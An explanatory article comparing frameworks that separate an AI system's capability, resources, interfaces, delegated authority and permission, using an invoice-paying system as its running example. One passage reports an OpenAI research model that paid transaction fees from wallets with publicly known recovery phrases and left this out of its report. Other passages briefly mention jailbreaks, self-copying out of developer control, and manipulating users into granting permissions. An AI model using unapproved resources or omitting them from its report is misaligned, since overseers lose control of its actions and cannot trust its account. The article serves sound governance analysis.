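# Capability, resources, interfaces, authority and permission: frameworks for the sources of AI influence

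## What are the sources of an AI system's influence?

The influence of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the difference its outputs or actions make to what happens, either directly or through people who act on them. It depends partly on the system's capabilities, as measured by tests, and partly on the data and money the system can use, the technical channels it acts through, the decisions people have handed to it, and the rules that forbid its acts or give them legal effect. Writers in AI safety, law and political philosophy separate these sources mainly to judge how much harm a system could do and where people could limit that harm.

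A simple example is an AI system that pays a company's invoices. When a supplier sends a bill, the system has to work out what the company owes, which may mean noticing that the supplier has already billed for the same goods (capability). It has to see the ledger (resources) and reach the bank's software (interface). Someone at the company must have entrusted it with spending decisions (delegated authority). The bank and the law must also accept the orders it issues, which involves both institutional permission and a legal standing called institutional power.

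The field has no settled vocabulary. Eleven terms keep the parts of the case separate:

| Term | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do on a specified kind of task when it has what the task requires | Working out the right sum from a bill and a ledger |
| Propensity | A system's tendency to behave in a certain way when it is able to | Querying a doubtful bill instead of paying it |
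| Resources | The data, computing power, memory, money and help that a deployed system can use | The ledger, the account balance, a clerk who answers questions |
| Interface | A technical channel through which a system receives information or acts | The connection to the bank's software |
| Technical permission | A setting that software or hardware enforces, and that lets a system perform an operation or stops it | A ceiling on single payments in the bank's software |
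| Delegated authority | The right, which a person or organisation gives, to take certain decisions on their behalf | The finance director's decision to let the system settle routine bills |
| Institutional permission | What laws, regulators, contracts or an organisation's rules allow people to use a system for | Bank terms that allow software to submit orders |
| Institutional power | A standing under rules that makes an act count as something, such as a binding contract | The order counts as the company's own |
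| Affordance | In AI auditing, a resource or opportunity in the environment through which a system can affect the world | A payment page that someone left logged in |
| Autonomy | How far a deployed system acts without a person's approval of each step | Paying overnight, as against queueing bills for a signature |
| Deployment | A model together with its tools, data, users, rules and place of use | The model, the ledger, the bank link, the staff and the limits |

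### One source removed at a time

If an invoice system loses its capability but keeps its resources, interfaces, authority and permission, it still sends payments, though in the wrong amounts or to the wrong firms. Its influence has not shrunk. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on design properties for AI systems, treats ability and authority as separate attributes of both people and AI agents. It adopts the rule that authority should not exceed ability, and that responsibility, which it reserves for humans, should not exceed authority. An invoice system that misreads discount clauses but is authorized to release any sum breaks the first part of that rule.

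Without the ledger, the system can read the bill but has nothing to check it against, and even a correct order fails if there is no money in the account. But a missing resource does not always stop a system. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model had to deploy programs on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain network, but nobody had given it a funded wallet for the transaction fees. After failing to obtain free test tokens, the model searched for wallets whose recovery phrases were publicly known, checked 362 addresses and paid from one that held enough. The model did not mention this in its report on the finished job. The tokens had no monetary value, so the harm was slight, but the operator's list of what it had supplied did not cover everything the model could use. The case also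 involves propensity, since another system with the same skills and no funds might have stopped and asked.

Without a connection to the bank, the invoice system can only recommend a payment, and a clerk has to type it in. The system keeps nearly as much influence as before if the clerk just copies its figures, but little if the clerk checks every one. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about text-only systems in general, which can have indirect influence whenever people rely on their recommendations.

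Removing delegated authority has a less predictable result. Suppose the finance director takes back all spending decisions. If the bank's software requires the director's confirmation, the orders wait in a queue. If the director has only announced the change by email, the system can still send them. *The API was built for applications*, a commentary in SC Media, describes a small incident of the second kind in Melbourne. A man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The booking interface did not check whether a caller had the right to cancel other members' reservations, and the assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not restore it.

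Companies can also delegate too much. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, from the trade outlet PYMNTS, points out that an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines duties that accountants assign to different people. Some finance chiefs respond by using technical permissions to enforce limits on the agent's authority. They tie each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account, so the agent cannot change the payment after a person has approved it.

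Suppose a company's AI system orders a payment to a supplier, but the bank's terms forbid orders from software. The bank may reject the order. If the bank's software fails to detect the violation, however, the supplier is paid even though the company has broken its contract with the bank. A rule against using a system for some purpose does not by itself cancel what the system does. Other rules determine whether the order counts as the company's, which is a question of institutional power.

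### A payment that nobody authorised

Suppose now that the director never delegated anything, but the system holds the company's bank credentials and sends a payment order that passes the bank's security check. Section 4-A-202 of New York's commercial code closely fits this situation, although it does not mention AI. Under it, an order is authorised if the person named as sender authorised it, or if the law of agency (the rules on when one party's acts bind another) binds that person to it. But where the bank and customer have agreed on a security procedure, an order can also take effect as the customer's "whether or not authorized" (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025).

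The procedure must be a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders. Courts judge this by factors that include the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual orders and the procedures that similar customers and banks use. The bank must also prove that it accepted the order in good faith, met its duties under the procedure, and followed any recorded instruction from the customer restricting which orders it may accept.

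On this reading, the invoice system can bind the company without any delegated authority, because it had the interface, the technical permission and, through the statute, the institutional power. The company's best protection is a recorded instruction, given to the bank in time, to refuse any order above 10,000 dollars without a second signature. If nothing in their agreement conflicts with that instruction, a bank that pays out 12,400 dollars on the system's order alone cannot rely on this route.

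Better logs do not give an agent authority it lacks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a scheme for purchases by AI agents, creates records that can show what information each participant saw when someone disputes a transaction. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), these records do not help when the agent buys something its user did not approve. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the current technical standards for AI agents generally. It says they can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it, under what legal authority it acted, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The paper proposes a legal registry for AI systems to fill this gap, so its authors have some stake in the gap being wide. The New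 York rule suggests, however, that the law can sometimes settle whose order a payment was without finding that anyone approved it.

### Two senses of "access"

People use the word "access" both for what a system can reach and for who may use the system. Sienicki and Sienicki use it in the first sense, for any channel through which a system influences the outside world. The channel may be a software tool, an organisation's workflow or a human who acts on the output, so their term is broader than "interface". The philosopher Lazar (2024) uses the second sense in *Automatic Authorities*, where he writes that AI empowers those who have access to it, and that these are generally people who already have advantages.

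Reach and use can vary independently. A company might let all 500 employees query the invoice system but cut its link to the bank, or it might let only the finance director use the system but connect it to every account. Restricting who can use the system makes deliberate misuse harder, but it does not prevent mistakes the system makes while working for a legitimate user. Narrower reach limits the damage from both misuse and mistakes. A developer's claim to have "restricted access" to a powerful model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the developer limited who can use the model or what the model can reach.

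### Ability and opportunity

Philosophers distinguished what an agent can do from what its circumstances allow long before anyone applied the distinction to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses the example of a trained tennis player. She has the *specific* ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a ball and racquet. She loses it when she is miles from any court without a racquet, but she keeps the *general* ability. Capability, as the table defines it, resembles general ability. The invoice system is still capable of reconciling accounts when it is locked out of the ledger, but it needs access to the ledger to have influence.

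The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between *narrow* abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, and *wide* abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Perfect duplicates share all their narrow abilities. Such duplicates are rare among people but normal for software, since a company can run identical copies of a model in a test laboratory and at a bank. General abilities can also be more or less *local*. A player may be able to serve only on a windless day, and a system may reconcile clean digital bills but fail on smudged scans, so a capability claim needs to name the kind of task. The analogy is limited because the encyclopedia applies the term "abilities" only to agents and their actions, and whether a model is an agent is open to dispute. The encyclopedia also reports an older sense of "affordance", from the psychologist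 J. J. Gibson, meaning a possibility for action that something provides, such as the walkability of a trail.

In political theory, the same contrast goes back to Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). Morriss used "ability" for what a person could do under suitable conditions and "ableness" for what they can do with the opportunities they actually have. Ableness can be competitive in a way that ability is not. For example, two equally good invoice systems cannot both spend the last 10,000 dollars in a shared account, even though each has the ability to spend it.

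Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, argued that Morriss's distinction between ableness and ability fails logically, although a similar normative distinction remains important for understanding power and liberty. He used the example of the pivotal voter, the committee member whose vote turns a losing side into a winning one. The political theorist Brian Barry had credited this voter with ableness but not ability. Dowding denied the voter both, because every member has the same resource, a vote, and whose vote is decisive is a matter of chance that depends on how the other members' preferences line up.

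Morriss had called it a fallacy to reduce power to resources. In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding (2008) replied that the reduction works if one measures resources relationally, since the power of money depends on how much of it other people have. An inventory of an AI system's own budget, data and tools therefore cannot establish its influence, because a million dollars gives its holder far more influence in a village market than in a currency market.

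### Power to and power over

Lazar starts by distinguishing "power to", which in its broadest use just means ability, from "power over", which is a relation between parties. At a minimum, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She may affect his interests directly, change his options, or shape his beliefs and desires. The invoice system increases the company's power to settle a thousand bills in a night, and it also gives someone power over a small supplier who needs the money by Friday.

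Lazar measures "power over" by its degree, its scope (how much of the subject's life it affects) and its concentration (how many people it covers). One company's invoice system has narrow scope and few subjects. If a single vendor's model decided the order of payment for half the firms in a region, concentration would rise steeply even if the model's capability did not change.

Whether the system or its owner holds this power depends on who controls the system. In Lazar's account, a program that applies fixed rules is a tool, and the people who installed it have the power. But if a system can substantially affect someone, could have acted differently, and is not under another agent's effective control, it very likely has power itself. He counts dialogue systems such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. His conclusion seems premature because their developers can retrain or withdraw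 them. Whether these systems hold power depends largely on whether such slow remedies amount to effective control over millions of conversations.

Lazar also uses "authority" in a different sense. Under his moral and political standard of "proper authority", the people who exercise power must be the right people to do so. Even if a finance director validly delegates to the vendor's model the choice of which suppliers wait, the suppliers may still ask who gave the vendor that position over a whole region's trade.

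### Why the separation matters for catastrophic risk

Sienicki and Sienicki apply distinctions of this kind to human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment. They argue that identical models can carry different risks, because one copy may run in an isolated test environment while another uses tools or contributes to consequential decisions. For example, the invoice model cannot bankrupt anyone while it works on a fictitious ledger in a laboratory, but it could do serious damage with one confident mistake if it were connected to the system through which a country's banks settle their debts.

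Conversely, a system of limited ability can become highly consequential through wide deployment or a critical role, even without skill at planning or deception. The Sienickis' paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but a historical case supports this half of the argument. Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme on which a Royal Commission reported in 2023, as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. Its central calculation spread a person's annual income evenly over fortnights, which any spreadsheet can do, but it had serious consequences because the state had the power to demand repayment.

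None of this predicts catastrophe. As the Sienickis insist, an argument for an existential outcome has to explain how the harm would spread, why safeguards would fail and why recovery would be impossible. Separating the sources of influence does weaken the common inferences that a system with a high test score is very dangerous and that one with a low score is safe. It also gives operators more remedies, since they can reduce some risks by cutting a connection or requiring a signature, without retraining the model. Restricting autonomy alone would miss cases in which a person uses a closely supervised system to do harm. Limits on reach also need continuing enforcement, because operators tend to give a useful system more to do, and the restrictions in place on its first day may no longer apply a year later.

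## How do existing frameworks divide them?

Several published frameworks separate an AI system's own abilities from what its surroundings add, usually the tools and data it can reach. They differ much more on authority and permission, which some merge and others barely mention. The words "capability" and "affordance" are also used in conflicting senses. Much of the variation arises because the frameworks serve different users, such as auditors, model developers and companies that use AI agents, who have different decisions to make.

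### Capability with and without the means to use it

One of the most detailed schemes comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues asked what auditors could check before an AI system causes a catastrophe. They start from a system's effects on the world and work backwards through the causes. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its affordances, capabilities and propensities. Capabilities and propensities depend on the algorithms the system has learned, and those depend on the computing power and data used in training. The earliest causes are the developer's decisions about training, deployment and security, and the laws and institutions that shape those decisions.

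Sharkey and colleagues divide capability into three grades. *Absolute* capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. *Contextual* capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. *Reachable* capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances it could obtain from its present position. Their example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could find a calculator online if it had a web browser.

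The invoice system illustrates all three kinds of capability. While nobody is running the trained model, it has the absolute capability to detect duplicate bills but no contextual capabilities. Once the company runs the model and sends it bills, reading and totalling them become contextual capabilities. It still cannot detect duplicates without the ledger. Detecting them is a reachable capability if the system can email a clerk who would send the ledger, but remains only an absolute capability if the system has no way to get it.

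The definition of absolute capability has no clear limit. Taken literally, "any hypothetical set" of affordances includes a connection to a far better AI system, which would let even a weak model deliver expert answers. A test of absolute capability therefore has to specify which tools and helpers count. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in later work at Apollo, describe capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and sufficient resources. That is easier to test, although the tester still has to decide which resources are sufficient.

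Propensities are harder to test than capabilities. A single success proves a capability, but an auditor has to test a representative sample of situations to establish a propensity. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, usually refused when users asked for harmful content, but some users obtained it through "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat such refusals. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, the model was capable of producing the content and had a propensity not to. Repeated failures do not prove that a capability is absent, since the testers may not have found the right prompt.

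The framework groups resources, interfaces and technical permissions as "affordances". These depend on how widely people distribute the system, which devices and software it connects to, whether it learns from live interaction, and which guardrails restrict it. However, Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and retrieval databases (documents that a system searches while it works) as parts of the system itself, because they can change its capabilities. For example, a model with no hacking skill might acquire some from a manual in its prompt.

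Sharkey and colleagues mainly recommend that auditors review any decision to expand a system's affordances. Connecting the invoice system to the bank would require an audit even if the model had not changed. The same would apply during training if the model learned by talking to real people, so they regard affordances as a more direct cause of risk than whether a model is in training or in use. They treat capability and affordances as independent dimensions, but expect them to rise together in very capable systems, because thieves have more reason to steal such systems and the systems may become able to copy themselves out of the developer's control.

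### Limiting what surrounds the system

Stix and colleagues leave capabilities and propensities aside in their "playbook" for policymakers on loss of control. They define loss of control as events where people cannot contain a harmful AI system, or can do so only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. They agree that rules based on capability would be ideal, but they see three obstacles.

Experts disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control. They also disagree about what makes up the capabilities they name, for example whether a system that sustains itself and adapts without human help must also be able to copy itself before it becomes dangerous in this way. Nobody can say with confidence what level of any capability would be too much. Anthropic defined one of its thresholds as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher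 at the company. Google DeepMind defined a comparable one by whether AI had substantially accelerated AI progress. Neither definition mentions loss of control, and thresholds for single capabilities usually don't cover what several could do in combination.

The playbook therefore concentrates on three "extrinsic" factors, those outside the system. The first, *deployment context*, covers what people use the system for and where. An army might use one system to transcribe archive documents and another to help select targets, with very different risks. Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to decide whether a context is "high-stakes", meaning that a malfunction could cause severe harm and set off failures faster than people could respond. They suggest critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as candidates. They also advise tracing how a failure might spread through connected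 systems, and they would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the safeguards.

The playbook defines *affordances* as Sharkey and colleagues do. For each one, the policymaker asks whether the task requires it, considers every action the affordance would make possible and the harm that could follow, and limits it accordingly. *Permissions* authorise a system to use its capabilities through those affordances. For permissions, the playbook follows the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. It asks policymakers to weigh the benefits of wider permissions against the loss of human oversight, and to allow for the possibility that a future system could manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances or permissions.

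A system may be able to read a social media site without permission to publish there, or may have permission to publish but no connection to the site. For the invoice system, the bank link is the affordance, and the authorisation to release payments through it is the permission.

The playbook's use of "permission" is ambiguous, however. Stix and colleagues define it in terms of what a system is *authorised* to do, but also describe it as whether developers have *enabled* the system to act. In the Melbourne gym case, what the system was authorised to do differed from what it was enabled to do, so least privilege provides little protection unless software enforces it.

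The playbook also depends on capability more than its design suggests. To consider every action that an affordance makes possible, an assessor has to judge what the system could do with it. A tool for running code adds little to what a system can do if it can only write short scripts, but much more if it can find unknown security flaws. Stix and colleagues say only that their approach "largely" sidesteps the uncertainty about capabilities. They also acknowledge that companies and governments will have incentives to loosen restrictions, because restrictions make systems less useful, and that more advanced systems might find ways around the restrictions or persuade people to lift them.

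### The European list of risk sources

The European Union uses a related division in guidance for AI companies. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. An appendix, available online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 "affordances and other systemic risk sources" as potential sources of systemic risk.

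Some capabilities on the first list pair with affordances on the third. "Capabilities to use tools" pairs with "access to tools", the ability to control physical systems with access to those systems, and the ability to operate autonomously with the level of human oversight, which includes the degree of autonomy the model has in use. A provider that followed these lists would ask both whether its model could operate a bank's software and whether customers were likely to connect it to a bank.

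The third list is much more varied than the other two. It includes computing power and tools, but also the number of users, how easily someone could steal the model, the balance between attackers and defenders, and use of the model for unsuitable purposes. Commentators therefore explain "affordance" differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the degree of human oversight as its example, whereas AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives access to tools. Both examples are correct. The category draws a provider's attention to conditions outside the model, but it groups together things that different people control. For instance, the provider can strengthen its security against theft, but a customer usually decides how many of an invoice system's payments a clerk should check.

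Providers use the lists during the first stage of their risk assessment. They compile possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, then analyse the nature and sources of each risk to decide which are systemic. Four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

At this stage, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. A model's reach can contribute to a systemic risk but is not enough without these capabilities. A simple calculation like the one behind Robodebt would therefore fall outside the chapter no matter how many people it affected, although other EU rules might cover it.

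The chapter applies to providers of models, not to every company that builds a system with one. Providers must still consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power it can use while running. They may use a change in affordances as a trigger for a new, lighter evaluation. Their full evaluations must match the tools and supporting software they expect customers to use.

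The treatment of affordances is less consistent when a provider wants to show that a new model is as safe as an existing one. The provider must confirm that there are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that would materially increase the risk. That clause does not name affordances, so a new tool would have to be identified under the more general conditions, which require the provider to rule out materially different risk scenarios and other reasonable grounds for concern.

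The Code is voluntary. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission confirmed in an opinion of 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of the relevant articles of the AI Act. Following it helps a company demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence, and companies that do not sign must show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may withdraw at any time, and the EU's AI Office will review the text at least every two years. The lists of risk sources may therefore change, but the legal duty to assess systemic risks comes from the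 Act and applies whether or not a company signs.

### Conflicting meanings of "capability" and "affordance"

Apollo and the EU use "capability" for something a model still has without its tools. By contrast, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents an Agentic Risk and Capability Framework in which capabilities are the actions an AI agent can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has access to. If a company disconnects the invoice system from the bank, the system loses its payment capability in this sense but keeps its absolute capability in Apollo's.

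The word "affordance" changes meaning too. Khoo and colleagues take it from a 1991 definition by Gaver, for whom affordances are properties of the external environment that make actions possible. They apply it to an agent's *components* (its language model, tools, instructions and memory) and its *design* (how agents work together, their roles and access controls, and the monitoring of their actions). They therefore count the language model as an affordance, whereas Apollo treats it as the core of the system, surrounded by affordances. The model also fits Gaver's definition poorly, since it is hardly external to the agent. Monitoring fits poorly too, because its purpose is to observe and restrain actions rather than enable them.

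Khoo and Foo, of GovTech Singapore, wrote the framework with Lee for organisations that use many agents and cannot analyse each one from scratch. An organisation identifies an agent's capabilities from a list of 13, including planning, running code and making business transactions. It then looks up the risks of each capability, component and design choice in a register. Each entry combines the element where the risk begins, a type of failure (a fault in the agent, manipulation by an outsider or a malfunctioning tool) and the resulting harm. The register also lists recommended technical controls at three levels of importance.

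Defining capability by actions has practical advantages. Many interchangeable tools can search the web, while a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub allows many kinds of action, so rules for individual tools would soon be out of date. Managers without technical training can also understand "this agent can make payments" more easily than a benchmark score. And an organisation that buys its models has little control over their underlying skill, but it can decide which actions to make available to them.

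The drawback is that when an organisation replaces a model with a more skilful one and keeps the same tools, its list of executable actions may not change, even though the new model could use those actions in ways the old one could not. Someone using the framework can notice the change only by reviewing the language model as a component. The definition also fits some of the 13 capabilities badly. Planning is a skill, not an action on a tool, and the framework defines "tool use" as choosing the right tool for a task, which is close to the EU's sense of capability.

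Other capabilities on the list combine several sources of influence. "Official communication" means publishing statements that formally represent an organisation, through approved channels and without human oversight. To do this, an agent needs writing skill, an interface for publishing, delegated authority, autonomy, and the standing for its statements to count as the organisation's own. If an agent sends a regulator a letter that nobody approved, investigators will have to examine each of these separately to find out which one went wrong.

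This confusion can cause practical errors when people share reports. Suppose a supplier tells a customer that it has "removed the payment capability" from a model. If the supplier disconnected the bank link, the customer can restore the capability by accident when installing new software. If the supplier retrained the model so that it no longer knows how to make payments, reconnecting the bank will not be enough to restore the capability. The customer should ask what the supplier changed and whether anyone tested the model with the bank link restored.

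### Authority as part of an agent, and power by kind

The frameworks above mostly focus on preventing harm, and none gives delegated authority its own heading. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) does, as part of a theoretical design for agents that pursue goals with little human intervention. Sifakis describes an agent by its mission, its faculties (its means of carrying out the mission), the constraints its environment imposes, and the internal conditions it needs to keep working. The faculties are capabilities, competencies, aptitudes and authority.

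Competencies are powers of reasoning, and aptitudes are social skills such as negotiation. Authority covers an agent's roles and its power relationships with other agents. For example, any self-driving car should have the capabilities needed to drive safely, but a police car also has the authority to stop other vehicles. For Sifakis, capabilities determine whether an action is "physically or procedurally feasible", and they include certified ones such as a driving licence. In the terms used earlier, a licence is an institutional permission, so Sifakis's "capabilities" include something that a regulator could cancel without changing the agent's skill.

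He also separates limits that an agent cannot break from rules that it can. A vehicle cannot drive through concrete barriers, but it can run a red light and face sanctions. Similarly, an invoice system cannot exceed a payment limit built into the bank's software, but it can violate a clause in the bank's terms.

An agent's authority depends on what other people have decided, although calling it a faculty makes it sound like something the agent possesses. In Sifakis's design, an agent plans its actions using a knowledge base that includes a description of its own faculties. If the finance director withdraws the invoice system's spending authority and nobody updates that description, the system will keep planning payments as if it were still allowed to make them. Sifakis partly allows for this through "social recognition", the condition that other agents accept an agent in its role. But other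 agents can also fail to notice the withdrawal, so a designer needs an external record that the agent checks before it acts.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, have a much broader subject. They regard some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and want to adapt constitutional checks and balances to include them. They distinguish five kinds of power:

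- *economic* power, to allocate or withhold resources;
- *epistemic* power, to control data and information systems;
- *narrative* power, to shape opinion and behaviour through communication;
- *authoritative* power, to command on the basis of recognised legitimacy;
- *physical* power, to use or restrain force and movement.

This classification concerns the kind of power an actor exercises, whereas the other frameworks mostly concern where its influence comes from. A single source can support several kinds of power. Access to the ledger gives the invoice system epistemic power if the system controls what managers know about their suppliers, and economic power if it decides which supplier to pay first. The classification could help a legislature notice that one type of system is gaining influence over a whole market, but it would not help an engineer decide which connection to remove. Parra-Orlandoni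 and colleagues use "capabilities" in yet another sense, to mean functions such as deciding, coordinating and setting norms. In this sense, a system's capabilities are close to the influence it already has.

They argue that AI's legitimacy is only borrowed from the people who delegate their judgement to it, and that a conspicuous failure can destroy it. In 2020, the UK government cancelled exams during the COVID-19 pandemic and used an algorithm to grade students instead. The algorithm systematically downgraded students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government returned to teachers' assessments. The case supports their claim, but it also raises doubts about calling such an algorithm an actor. The paper's criterion is that other actors cannot easily bypass or override an actor's influence, yet the government ended the algorithm's influence by withdrawing the authority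 it had delegated.

### The terms side by side

The table gives the nearest equivalent in each framework for the five sources. Few of the terms match exactly.

| Framework | Capability | Resources | Interfaces | Authority | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | Absolute capability | Affordance, but prompts and retrieval databases are part of the system | Affordance | No separate term | Guardrails, which limit affordances; laws come under "governance and institutions" |
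| Stix and colleagues | Capability, which the playbook sets aside | Affordance | Affordance | Permission | Permission |
| EU Code (European Commission) | Capability | Affordance, such as computing power | Affordance, such as access to tools | Affordance, as the level of human oversight | No separate term; release strategy is an affordance |
| Khoo and colleagues | Cognitive capability; the language model is a component | Component, such as memory | Component (tools); the actions they allow are capabilities | Part of some capabilities, such as official communication | Design, as roles and access controls |
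| Sifakis | Competency, aptitude and physical capability | Operating condition, such as energy or computation | Operating condition, as communication | Authority | Norm, or certified capability |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | No separate term; "capability" means a function in society | Economic or epistemic power | No separate term | Authoritative power | Legal frameworks that support authoritative power |

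The frameworks differ most in the columns for authority and permission. Stix and colleagues put both under one term, so a completed playbook might not show whether a system exceeded its software settings or what a manager had approved. The EU Code has no entry for a manager's decision to delegate, so an assessor can record it only indirectly, through the level of oversight. None of the six frameworks has a separate heading for institutional power, the standing that made a payment order count as the company's own under New York's commercial code. This omission matters little for harms such as cyberattacks, because the damage does not depend on legal recognition, but it matters more for payments, contracts and official decisions.

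### One database login under six frameworks

Suppose the company gives the invoice system a login to its supplier database that lets the system read and change suppliers' bank details. Sharkey and colleagues would class the login as an affordance and call for a deployment audit. If the company instead copied the database into the system's retrieval store, the copy would become part of the system, and auditors would have to re-evaluate the system's capabilities. The system would have nearly the same information in both cases, but only the login would let it change a live record and divert a payment.

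The playbook by Stix and colleagues classes the login as an affordance and the rights to read and change records as permissions. The assessor would ask whether the system needs to change bank details and, if not, make the login read-only. The EU Code treats the login as access to tools. The model's provider must consider foreseeable connections of this kind in general, but the company that issues this login has no duties under the chapter unless it is also a provider.

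Khoo and colleagues would divide the login among their three elements. The tool that connects to the database is a component, the rights belong to the design, and reading or changing records is a capability called "file and data management". Two of their sample risks apply directly. An agent could overwhelm the database with repeated or inefficient queries, so the assessor would limit the number of queries. A badly built tool could also fail to check a user's identity or permissions before it performs a privileged action, so the assessor would test the tool's identity checks.

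In Sifakis's terms, the login is a capability because it makes an action feasible, and it also reflects authority if it comes with membership of a privileged group, such as the finance team. In Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' framework, the login increases the system's epistemic power and, if the system can redirect money, its economic power. The framework does not imply any particular setting for the account.

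The choice of heading would make little difference in ordinary cases, because an assessor who carefully followed any of the first four frameworks would probably recommend narrow rights and some form of testing. The headings matter more when the company later revokes the login. An assessor using the definition by Khoo and colleagues could remove "file and data management" from the system's list of capabilities, along with the associated controls. An assessor using Apollo's grades would record the absolute capability as unchanged and ask whether it is still reachable. If an old password remains in a file the system can read, the second assessor has a reason to look for it, while the first may have already dropped the control that would have detected its use.

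A written rule can lead to a similar mistake. Suppose the company tells staff that the system may only read bank details but doesn't remove its right to change them. An assessor who records this as a restricted permission might conclude that the risk is under control, even though the software would still accept a change. It is safer to record separately the login, the rights the software enforces, the manager who approved the system's use of the database, and the rules that apply to the data. If a supplier's bank details then change without explanation, the company can check each entry in turn.

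## Can the sources be combined in a formula?

Several writers have proposed formulas for how an AI system's influence depends on its sources, but no one has measured any of the quantities in them in real systems. The attempts covered here are all preprints from 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. One lists the factors without specifying how they combine, while another gives a specific sum of products. Work on combined permissions raises another problem for any method that scores the factors one at a time, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

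### A function with no fixed form

Sienicki and Sienicki write the "effective power" of a deployed AI system as

F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c stands for the system's relevant cognitive capabilities, a for its autonomy, r for the resources it can use, d for the authority people have delegated to it, and k for coordination and coupling, meaning its links with other systems, people and organisations. The symbol η covers the surroundings, including institutions and controls. Effective power is close to influence as defined earlier. The formula has no separate term for interfaces, but r includes tools and communications, and η presumably includes technical permissions.

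The letter k covers correlated errors across systems, which the invoice example has so far left out. Suppose 300 firms use the same model to pay their bills, and the model misreads a new kind of discount clause. All 300 then underpay the same suppliers in the same week. No firm's system has become more capable or gained any authority, and the systems have not communicated with each other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that shared models, data or instructions can produce such errors without any AI directing the process.

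The expression works as a checklist and makes no predictions. Sienicki and Sienicki don't give F a functional form or a scale of measurement. They don't require every factor to be present or assume that more of a factor means more risk. A company could, for example, use extra capability to check its payments or spend extra resources on monitoring. They also distinguish effective power from harm.

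Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying the factors, which would be an obvious way to complete the formula. A product is zero whenever any factor is zero, so a brilliant system with no access to anything would score zero. Using a product therefore amounts to claiming that every factor is necessary. They think this claim needs a separate justification for each route to harm, and they give counterexamples. A single action can have lasting effects even if the system stops running right afterwards. A system without tools can act through people, as described earlier. An invoice system that needs a clerk's signature for every payment has no autonomy, so a product would give it no influence even if the clerk signed everything.

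Different routes to harm also involve different factors. Sienicki and Sienicki list autonomy, persistence and strategic competence among the relevant variables for a system that pursues the wrong objectives by itself. For harmful use by a person, they list only capability, external access, the severity of the misuse and the weakness of the safeguards. A single formula that multiplied the factors for both routes would rate an obedient system used by a fraudster as safe because the system had little autonomy.

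They sketch one alternative, in which the factors are added together, with an extra amount for some pairs. An S-shaped function, the sigmoid, then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the total starts at −4, capability adds 1, access adds 1, and having both adds another 4. The score is 0.02 with neither factor, 0.05 with one of them and 0.88 with both. In this formula, capability and access matter mainly in combination, but neither is strictly necessary.

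The numbers in that example are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. A formula with five factors needs a starting value, five individual weights and ten weights for pairs, so there are 16 numbers to estimate from very few serious incidents. Sienicki and Sienicki say that neither the shape of their function nor its coefficients are calibrated. They also warn that scoring every factor from 0 to 1 does not make the factors interchangeable, so an autonomy score of 0.5 is not equivalent to a capability score of 0.5.

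### The competence circuit

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, does commit to a form. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, describes an agent's real-world impact, which he calls competence, as

IKC + KC + C

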